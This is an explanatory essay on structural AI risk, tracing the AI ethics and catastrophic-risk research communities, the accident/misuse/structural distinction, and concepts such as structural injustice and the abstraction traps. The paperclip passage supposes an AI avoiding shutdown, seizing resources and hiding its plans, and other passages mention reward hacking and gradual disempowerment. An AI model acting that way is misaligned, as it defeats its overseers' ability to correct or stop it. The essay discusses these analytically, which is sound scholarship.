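# Structural AI Risk as Common Ground Between AI Ethics and Catastrophic-Risk Researchers

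## Who are the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers?

Much of the research on how artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people comes from two groups. The first, AI ethics researchers, study how fair, accountable and transparent AI systems are, and how they affect the societies that use them. In a typical project, they check whether a score that judges consult treats Black and white defendants alike. The second group studies how advanced AI could kill very many people, end human control or permanently damage civilisation. Most writers call this field "AI safety", but engineers also use that phrase for keeping a self-driving car from crashing, so "catastrophic-risk researchers" is more exact.

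*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and that both want robust regulation. But the two groups have mostly worked separately, and in 2023 they quarrelled in public. From 2019, some catastrophic-risk researchers argued that AI can do damage through the incentives and institutions around it, even when no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one. AI ethics scholars had long explained harm in similar terms. Whether an account of harm that starts from incentives, institutions and power could bring the groups together depends largely on who they were when the idea appeared.

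### AI ethics

The field grew largely within computer science. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace it to people in data mining who, over about fifteen years, became aware of possible bias in systems that learn from data. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica drew wide public attention to the problem with "Machine Bias", a study of racial inequality in the risk scores that courts use before trial. Legal scholars argued that such systems could violate anti-discrimination law.

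*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats ACM FAccT and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) as the two main venues for AI ethics. Both conferences date from 2018. FAccT opened in New York that February under a different name, when a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had been running for over four years. The organisers drew on computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law, and expected more than 450 people for 17 peer-reviewed papers. One of the two prize-winning papers examined a tool that predicts risk to children for a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A programme chair said its mix of statistical assessment and social context was the kind of work the conference hoped to encourage.

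The early field was more technical than its name suggests. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) labelled the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, allowing more than one label per paper. They classed 61.3% as science and engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social sciences and arts, and 9.9% as law. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, and accountability and transparency in 26% each. Most fairness papers dealt with differences in outcome between social groups. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and contained little about regulation.

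Andrus and colleagues found that fairness researchers also engaged actively with criticism from science and technology studies (STS), the social-science field that studies how technologies and societies shape each other. They found these researchers increasingly willing to discuss cases where the right technical fix is to have no system at all, such as police use of facial recognition.

Error rates in a risk score illustrate a typical problem. Suppose a court uses a tool that flags some defendants as likely to be arrested again. The numbers below are invented, but the problem is general.

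| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged and later rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Share of flags that prove right | 75% | 75% |
| Share of rearrested people whom the tool missed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of people never rearrested whom the tool flagged | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

By two measures the tool treats the groups identically. By the third, someone in group A who will never be rearrested is four times as likely to carry a flag as the same sort of person in group B. Better programming will not remove the conflict. Write *p* for the share of a group that is later rearrested, *v* for the share of flags that prove right and *m* for the share of rearrested people whom the tool misses. Simple counting then fixes the rate of false alarms:

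false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the tool never flags the wrong person or catches nobody. Somebody must decide which measures should be equal across the groups, and Andrus and colleagues call that choice a normative judgement about which biases to reduce. A reader with STS training would also ask where *p* came from, since arrest records reflect what the police did as well as what defendants did.

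Researchers in this field mostly value evidence about systems already in use, such as measured disparities, audits and interviews. But Laufer and colleagues counted only 23 papers, about a tenth of the total, that used original empirical data. Of the 75 that used an existing dataset, 17.3% used the records for COMPAS, the score that ProPublica had examined, and 18.7% used a public dataset on adult incomes.

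Foundations, government and the industry under study all funded the field. The funders of the 2018 conference included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found that Google had sponsored the conference in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two of the three. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla compare this industry funding with tobacco companies' funding of health research. They argue that it distorts research whatever the donor intends, but they do not claim that technology firms set out to steer the field, which they say they cannot prove.

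### Catastrophic-risk researchers

The central term in catastrophic-risk research is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people in the field came to it through effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources. Some also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. If future generations matter greatly and could be very numerous, even a small chance of extinction is a serious concern.

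In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warned about machines far more intelligent than people. A later paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", turned this worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure without doing the task the measure was meant to capture. Another was how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check.

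The field's standard worry is that people could lose control of an AI system vastly more capable than they are. In the stock example, engineers give such a system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It can't make paperclips once it is switched off, so avoiding the switch serves the goal. Acquiring more resources and hiding the plan until people are too weak to stop it also serve the goal. No one has programmed in any hostility, and the reasoning is much the same for other goals. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists three assumptions behind the argument: that such a machine is possible, that it could arrive in the not-too-distant future, and that without great care its goals may differ from human values. Each is open to dispute. Müller and Cannon, for instance, have objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work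 out that killing people is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could know what people think wrong and still have no reason to care.

Technical work in 2019 therefore concentrated on "value alignment", which means getting a system's objective to match what people want. One approach was inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, whereas the inverse method uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing. Researchers hope machines can use it to learn aims that people find hard to write down.

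In 2019, nobody could measure the failures of a superhuman system the way one can count false alarms in court records, so researchers relied on arguments, formal models and forecasts of when particular capabilities would arrive. Andrus and colleagues thought this left the work open to criticism, because the formal models often assumed perfectly rational agents and some of the discussion went little further than thought experiments about paperclips. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who worked in the field, were nearly as critical in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They described much of the thinking on existential risk as informally written or non-technical, and knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the subject explicitly and at length. Still, it would be odd to require documented cases of a disaster that might leave no survivors. This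 disagreement over what counts as evidence explains much of the later distrust.

Catastrophic-risk researchers, unlike AI ethics researchers, had no conference of their own. They met at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences and at talks hosted by laboratories, including OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The difference still mattered in 2025, when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled papers from both fields. They could take the ethics papers from two sets of proceedings, but had to build much of the safety collection from the output of 35 laboratories and other authors. Newer ideas often circulate first as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, a web forum. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that sustains itself through forums and career advice, forecasting, research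 papers and prize competitions. Someone could join as a student, find a job through the community and keep reading its research after work. Funding came from philanthropies that wanted to reduce existential risk and from some leaders of the AI industry.

### How far the two labels hold

The two groups met at the AIES conference in Honolulu in January 2019. Its *Program Guide* (2019) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute as sponsors, alongside Google, Facebook and Amazon. The programme committee included Solon Barocas, who had chaired the first fairness conference, and Stuart Russell, one of the best-known computer scientists to take extinction risk seriously. On the second morning, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had a paper on AI alignment and the theory of incomplete contracts. The next session included Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's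 study of what happens after auditors publicly name companies whose products perform worse for some groups. The study won best student paper. McKane Andrus, who later co-wrote the comparison of the two fields, co-wrote two papers at the meeting, one on alignment and one on justice in measurement.

However, a shared programme is only weak evidence that the groups work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it "compartmentalized coexistence" when groups attend the same venue but don't engage with each other's arguments, and a list of sessions cannot show whether that happened in Honolulu.

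Many people fit neither description, or fit both. Andrus and colleagues describe a third field, whose researchers study how robots and automated vehicles behave around people and worry mainly about physical accidents. Häggström, a mathematician, has tried to work on both sides but admits that he favors safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist or that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness. When Laufer and colleagues asked people connected with the fairness conference which further values it should take up, "safety" was among the answers. Only 60 of the 918 people they contacted completed the survey, so it is weak evidence of how common that view was.

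Some object to the labels. Bristow and colleagues observe that "ethics" is a poor name for one side, because longtermism is also a position in moral philosophy. "Safety" causes more resentment, because using the word only for extinction implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it singles out. "Near-term" and "long-term" have problems too, since discrimination will not end soon and dangerous systems may not be far off. "Ethics" and "safety" are still useful for describing conferences, funders and habits of argument, but much less useful for guessing what a particular researcher believes.

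### Accidents and misuse

In early 2019, people who wrote about the dangers of AI commonly divided them into accident risk and misuse risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call this a prevailing approach in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Both had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then a centre of research on existential risk. Accident risk is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Misuse risk is harm from a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose, such as producing a fake video to disrupt an election. Researchers usually try to prevent accidents by making systems more robust and easier to interpret, and to prevent misuse they consider limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability or what scientists publish.

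The paperclip machine is easy to classify as an accident, but the court's risk score is harder to place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe briefly mention "accidental algorithmic bias" as something a single company or country can deal with. Some bias is like that, as when a programmer uses a bad sample and a better one fixes the problem. But the tool in the example above did what its designers built it to do, and the court that relied on it meant no harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third, "structural" perspective because they had found cases in nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict that were neither accidents nor misuse.

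## What does it mean to call an AI risk structural?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that discussions of AI accidents and misuse tend to stop at the last step in a chain of causes. That step is either the system that did something unexpected or the person who used it badly. Policy then focuses on the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so policymakers could also intervene earlier. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "structure" to mean the environment in which people make decisions and the incentives it gives them, and they argued that a technology can change both.

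Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first illustration was the European railway system before the First World War. Railway schedules interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do it quickly and all at once. On one prominent account, this helped cause a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for explaining the idea than as proof that a technology has ever caused a war this way.

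### Would changing one person's behaviour help?

People who think about AI risk in terms of misuse or accidents look for a change in one agent that could make the harm much less likely. They might want to change a malicious person's motives, cut off that person's access, or have a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In describing the structural perspective, Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

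Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, add the reason: many hikers might set off the avalanche, and somebody would have to stop all of them. Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the word "many". Suppose each of *n* hikers has a chance *p* of starting an avalanche, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them starts it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

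The table uses an invented value of 5% for *p*.

| Hikers | Chance of an avalanche | If one hiker stays at home | If a gentler slope halves *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 22.4% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 71.8% |

With two hikers, keeping one at home helps about as much as changing the slope. With fifty, keeping one at home does almost nothing, even though each hiker is no more careless than before. So a risk is more structural when more others are ready to do the same thing. This matters for AI because only a few companies build the most capable systems. The formula also assumes that the hikers ignore each other, but rival companies react to what the others do. If one company slows down, the others might relax or hurry to take its customers.

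### AI's effect on structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI could put pressure on even competent, well-meaning decision-makers to make risky choices. Their fullest example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by being able to strike back after an enemy hits it, which requires missiles and submarines that the enemy can't find and destroy. Some analysts feared that AI would make these weapons much easier to track by collecting and processing far more data. A state that thought it might lose its weapons would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

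The same could happen in cyber conflict. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins.

The article also applies the idea outside security. AI could lead to monopolies if it gives large companies a growing advantage over small ones. It could make replacing workers with machines more attractive, and it could erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell. These effects are much closer to what AI ethics researchers study than a nuclear crisis is, but the article covers all three in one sentence.

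Dafoe's later chapter *AI Governance*, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, starts from the familiar worry that a race to build advanced AI will push competitors to cut corners on safety. Dafoe extends this worry to anything people value that gets in the way of winning, such as sustainability, privacy and equality, which global economic competition may already be eroding. If so, the same pressure could produce both an unsafe AI system and a loss of privacy. Dafoe gives these as possible examples, though, and does not measure how much of the damage comes from competition.

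### Structure's effect on AI

Existing incentives, in turn, shape what people do with AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

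Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more engineers, or better ones, might have helped, but they argue that reducing the risk also means changing the pressures. Governments usually do this at home through regulation and legal liability. It is harder between countries because no authority stands above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries built them and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". A government can know that such weapons are prone to accidents and still feel that it needs them.

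The Uber crash fits the avalanche comparison less well than the nuclear example does. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved that person's life. But one engineer could do little about the chance that some company under similar pressure would make a similar choice, so the comparison works better for the level of risk across an industry than for a single death.

If the causes lie in incentives and institutions, the people who study AI risk need to understand both. In 2019, those concerned with misuse were learning from fields such as biotechnology, and those concerned with accidents were learning from machine-learning engineers. Many initiatives also included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, who study how outcomes such as segregation, climate change and war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They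 thought social scientists, with some exceptions, had been slow to take an interest in AI. Their article does not mention the fairness conference, whose organisers had drawn on the social sciences a year earlier.

They also wanted more work on shared norms and institutions. For these to hold, countries must agree on what the problem is and what counts as a violation, and must be able to monitor compliance and punish violators. One of their examples of countries managing something similar was the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

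### A lens or a category?

By January 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone had noticed people using "structural risk" for somewhat different ideas. They argued that it is primarily a perspective and that there is no fixed list of structural risks. Accidents and misuse can be viewed from this perspective too. The Uber crash was partly an accident, but incentives also mattered. Incentives also matter if researchers publish a language model to build their reputations and someone else uses it for mass misinformation, even though that is partly misuse.

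For this reason, Clarke and Whittlestone say it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. Suppose a company releases a dangerous system because a rival is close behind and because its own testers missed a fault. Either removing the rival or testing better would have prevented the disaster, so each cause accounts for all of the harm and the "shares" add up to 200%. A better question is how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other interventions. They accept that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided one says so and admits that its boundaries are vague.

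A few of their examples involve no malice or incompetence. In one, capable and well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because they can't stay competitive otherwise, until the systems control the future. Later writers call a similar idea gradual disempowerment. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes this scenario very well.

Clarke later lost enthusiasm for the term, writing in a reply under the post that it mostly introduces "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of these. One could name each risk after whichever cause is mostly to blame, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean. Clarke kept the idea behind the term, since incentives are still one of the causes.

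Other writers kept using structural risk as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a work of legal scholarship, lists it alongside accident and misuse risks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, uses a similar division and calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical". There the term refers to what might happen if agents replace human operators on a large scale, and in that sense the remark is reasonable. It is much less reasonable when structural risk is treated as a lens. If a company rushes out an agent to keep up with its rivals and the agent wipes a customer's database, incentives have already helped to cause harm.

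### Krueger's objection to "accident"

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 research agenda on existential safety, wanted people to stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. He argues that calling a resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

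As formally defined, "accident" need not mean any of this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines accidents by what people intended and does not say whether they could have foreseen the harm. Several readers defended the word on similar grounds, and a long exchange followed about whether using it excuses anyone. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and that the main problem was treating accident and misuse as the only options.

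The law already makes finer distinctions, which a commenter under Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed: a person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, knowingly risk it, miss a risk they should have noticed, or have no way of knowing. Lawyers use "accident" only for the last. Engineers who turn off a brake because it makes their car look bad probably belong somewhere in the middle of this list.

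Krueger has a point about how people use the word. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, says accidents happen despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices. Its first example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which it attributes to a seal. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the same disaster to argue nearly the opposite. They compare it with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find that common structural mechanisms preceded each failure. They think organisations that build AI face the same dynamics, however capable their systems become. The comparison is suggestive, but all three cases ended badly, so they don't show how many organisations with the same habits never had a disaster.

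Specialists in industrial safety may find the argument a little odd, because in their field an accident can have a structural cause. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that the field separates an accident from a hazard, the condition that could lead to one, and looks for hazards in how organisations work.

Krueger also claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer. But their post rules out proportions of this kind. Krueger could still make the weaker claim that bad incentives play a necessary part in most plausible routes to catastrophe. In support, Krueger points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories of doom are full of races and of teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. These stories show what people in the field already assume, but they aren't evidence about what will happen.

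Incentives can explain an actor's behavior without excusing it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports that they saw one set of actors as most vulnerable to AI risks and another as most responsible for addressing them. It argues that the responsible actors have "structural reasons not to act", because they face competition while others bear much of the harm. The study calls this problem moral hazard, a term from economics, and points to regulation and liability as possible remedies.

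### Kilian's classification

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tried to make the idea more systematic. Kilian defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people and organisations around it. The paper sorts them by where the trouble begins:

- **Antecedent structural causes** begin in society. A company in a commercial or geopolitical race releases a system before testing it properly, or a norm of publishing everything puts a powerful model into the hands of a hostile state.
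- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology. The software that selects posts on social media gradually shifts what people want to see, or an AI system makes it easier to design a biological weapon.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** run both ways. Companies hurry to stay ahead, governments invest because they fear falling behind, and public money makes the companies hurry more.

The distinction between causes in society and causes in technology follows Clarke and Whittlestone, who took it from the 2019 article. Kilian adds feedback loops and gives a real example. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips out of distrust, and by Kilian's account this created a black market and sped up China's own chip-making. But Kilian also says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which makes it hard to treat the loops as a separate kind, and concedes that the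 sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". Some of the evidence is also thin, as when Kilian relies largely on what is "widely believed" about the effect of social media on the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election.

Kilian puts three drivers beneath these categories, trust, power and incentives, and follows them from individuals up to states and the whole world. Distrust between two states, for instance, might lead one to put untested AI into its defence systems before the other does. The paper also proposes an index, like those that companies use to judge political risk in a country. It would score how fast AI is spreading, how far businesses and armed forces have integrated it, whether policy is improving, and how much people and organisations depend on it. Kilian acknowledges that these scores would not measure any specific risk. They might show that a society is changing quickly,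 but a hospital's reliance on AI would raise the dependence score whether it led to better or worse treatment for patients.

### What the word still picks out

Kilian grants that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and use of the term keeps spreading. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), which draws on Kilian's work, uses "structural misalignment" for cases such as AI raising productivity while institutions fail to turn the gains into fairly shared welfare. If the same word covers this, a nuclear war and a disabled brake, readers learn very little from it about the harm itself.

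One could reserve the term "structural" for cases with neither bad intent nor incompetence, such as the railways or the hunt for hidden submarines. That category would be fairly clear, but it would leave out the Uber crash and most of what worries Krueger, who expects people to know about the danger and go ahead anyway.

Asking whether one agent could make a difference is more useful, because the answer affects who has to act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose co-authors include Dafoe, builds this question into its definition of structural risks. These are harms involving several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper lists structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes,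 but warns that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. It then sets structural risks aside because they often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is a sensible way to divide up a company's technical research, but it leaves the work on structural risks to others.

In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies made a similar point in an open letter calling for the means to pace AI development, which Zvi Mowshowitz reports on in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter, and the company endorsed it. Amodei could slow down Anthropic without anyone's help, so his signature suggests he believes that would not be enough. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because a chief executive who would rather not slow down alone has good reason to say that doing so won't work.

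Asking the same question about algorithmic bias suggests that it can be structural. The court's risk score produced false alarms at unequal rates because rearrest rates differed between the groups, and a different developer who kept the other two measures equal would face the same problem. Changing how the police make arrests might help, and so might changing what a judge does with a flag. By contrast, Shah and colleagues treat systems that unfairly reject loan applications from minority groups as misaligned, and look for the fault in the model or its training. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought a single company or country could deal with accidental bias.

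## What did ethics and science-studies scholars already mean by structure?

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked social scientists and historians for help in 2019, scholars had already been writing about harm without a culprit for fifty years. These scholars cared about incentives too, but many were more interested in people's positions: who starts with less, who has fewer choices, and which ordinary rules keep things that way. AI ethics researchers took this vocabulary from political philosophy, peace research, and science and technology studies (STS) and applied it to software.

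### Structural injustice

The philosopher Iris Marion Young explained structural injustice with a story about housing. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), a single mother called Sandy has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The only flats she can afford are far from the suburban shopping mall where she works, so she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. She then finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she no longer has. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years, and Sandy may end up homeless.

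Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young doesn't think she is merely unlucky either, because a shortage of cheap housing is predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and no large programme of non-profit building. The shortage comes from the normal behaviour of tenants, lenders, developers, planners and many others.

Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, routines and resources that people find already in place when they act, and physical things such as motorways and railway lines. People keep a structure going by acting sensibly within it. Families who think the suburbs are nicer move there, the suburbs get better schools and shops, and the neighbourhoods they left become poorer. Sandy can't afford to live in the suburbs partly because other families want to live there for some of the same reasons she does.

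In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young defines structural injustice as a situation in which institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power over them or abundant resources. Constraint alone does not make a structure unjust, since every social structure constrains people.

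Young's main example there is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and the workers who sewed a garment often received less than 6% of its retail price. Factory owners could say, sometimes truthfully, that they would lose orders to competitors if they raised wages, and the retailer could say that it did not own the factories.

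Courts usually look for a particular person or company whose voluntary action caused the harm. Young calls this the liability model, and still applies it to managers who break labour law and officials who let them. But if activists get one factory shut down, two more are likely to open somewhere else. Young therefore adds a "social connection model", under which everyone who contributes to the process that produces the harm shares responsibility for changing it.

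This kind of responsibility is mostly about the future, because the harm is still going on. It also puts normal practice itself in question, whereas a court looks for departures from normal practice. A shopper who boycotts one brand will not change conditions in the factories, so people can meet this responsibility only by organising with others. Young includes the workers among those responsible, because they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about the factories. She thinks people with more power have more responsibility, but leaves open how much each participant owes.

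Some philosophers doubt that participation itself makes people responsible. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that participation seems to matter only because most participants also meet some other condition: they keep the injustice going, benefit from it, have ties to its victims or can put it right. This objection is convincing. It implies that a retailer with large profits and thousands of suppliers would owe a great deal, while a poor shopper who buys the only shirt she can afford might owe almost nothing.

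### Injustice that a fairness measure misses

Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied Young's work to the study of risk scores. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), Kasirzadeh argues that algorithmic fairness researchers mainly propose mathematical measures of bias in an algorithm's outputs, and that this approach leaves out structural injustice. The measures mostly come from theories about how to distribute benefits and burdens, whereas Young asks about the institutions that produce those benefits and burdens.

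Sandy's case shows the difference. Even if every landlord in her city adopted a tenant-screening tool with identical error rates for every group, she would still need three months' rent, and the flats near the mall would still be too expensive.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, notes that schools tend to treat mainstream American English as correct and African American Language as ungrammatical. A developer could collect more samples of African American Language so that software makes fewer mistakes with it, but schools would still mark pupils down for using it. According to the paper, researchers also have to examine the beliefs about language behind the marking.

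*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) makes a related argument, using healthcare as its example. It treats AI bias as a form of structural injustice that arises when a system interacts with other social factors and worsens existing inequality. If that is right, the same program could be unjust in one hospital and harmless in another, and nobody could tell which by studying the program alone.

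Engineers can measure a false-alarm rate and regulators can enforce a limit on it, but Young's definition gives neither group a threshold. The definition is more useful for explaining why an equalised score leaves people badly off than for helping a court decide which score to buy.

### The abstraction traps

A more practical account appeared in January 2019, a month before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, drew on STS to criticise a habit that computer scientists learn on their first day. Abstraction means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. It makes software reusable. But fairness, they argue, is a property of a justice system or a labour market, so nobody can establish it by looking only inside the box. They describe five traps:

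- **Framing:** the researcher models the risk score but not the judge who reads it.
- **Portability:** a tool made for one setting, such as hiring, goes into another where different things matter. Even two courts may differ too much.
- **Formalism:** a formula replaces an idea that is partly about procedure and that people still dispute. It is illegal to fire someone because of race, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical.
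- **Ripple effect:** the tool changes the people around it. A score that predicts reoffending may lead judges to care more about locking people up and less about rehabilitation, which nobody has put into a number.
- **Solutionism:** the researcher never asks whether the court should have a tool at all.

The framing trap is easy to show with arithmetic. Suppose engineers have managed to equalise a tool's false alarms, so that it flags 10% of the people in each group who would never be rearrested. A judge then detains a share *a* of the people with a flag and a share *b* of those without one, and has no other way of telling who will be rearrested. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless people who end up in jail is

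*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people whom the tool flags | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged people whom the judge detains | 90% | 60% |
| Unflagged people whom the judge detains | 10% | 5% |
| Harmless people whom the judge detains | 18% | 10.5% |

The tool is equally accurate about harmless people in both groups, yet those in group A are much more likely to go to jail. Selbst and colleagues note that judges do not follow such scores consistently, so we may learn little about who is detained from a guarantee about the tool.

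Selbst and colleagues propose including people and institutions when drawing the boundary of the system. They cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for power. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can model everything, and suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical ones. This is a modest demand, and because the designer chooses the element, a company might study how judges read its score without ever examining how the police make arrests.

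Selbst and colleagues see this danger, and warn that researchers may favour the groups they already know and that people subject to a technology often have little voice in its design. STS scholars have found that a design often wins because a powerful company backs it, even when a rival design works better. Other critics of AI made corporate power their main subject.

### Who controls the research

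Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became president of the Signal Foundation, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power rather than fundamental scientific breakthroughs. A few large companies own these resources. Academics who want to study modern AI depend on these companies, which gain influence over what the public learns about AI and the business behind it. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

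The claim about scientific breakthroughs is easier to dispute than the claim about dependence. Better methods may matter much more than Whittaker allowed, but a university still needs computing power to test them on a large model. A doctoral student who needs access to a company's model has a reason to choose a question the company will tolerate, and hundreds of such choices could change a field without any bribery or censorship.

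Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, extended the argument from universities to government. They quoted Whittaker's remark that the companies "make the water in which AI research swims", and listed ways this happens, including joint appointments, sponsored doctorates and shared grants. They sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading or reinterpreting the law, and a frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

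These figures reflect what journalists reported, so they can't show how often a company changed a law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the extent of capture. Seventy-five of the articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and meetings that stayed private would not appear in any of them. The list still helps identify specific practices that a legislature could ban or require companies to disclose.

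Their "Big AI" includes OpenAI and Anthropic as well as older companies such as Google and Microsoft. Political-economy critics therefore study some of the firms that employ catastrophic-risk researchers, and may see research done there as part of the problem.

### Structural violence

Long before Young, the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung went further and called this kind of harm violence. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) defined violence as whatever causes the gap between what people's lives could be and what they are. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century probably involved no violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but a death from it today does, because the medicine exists.

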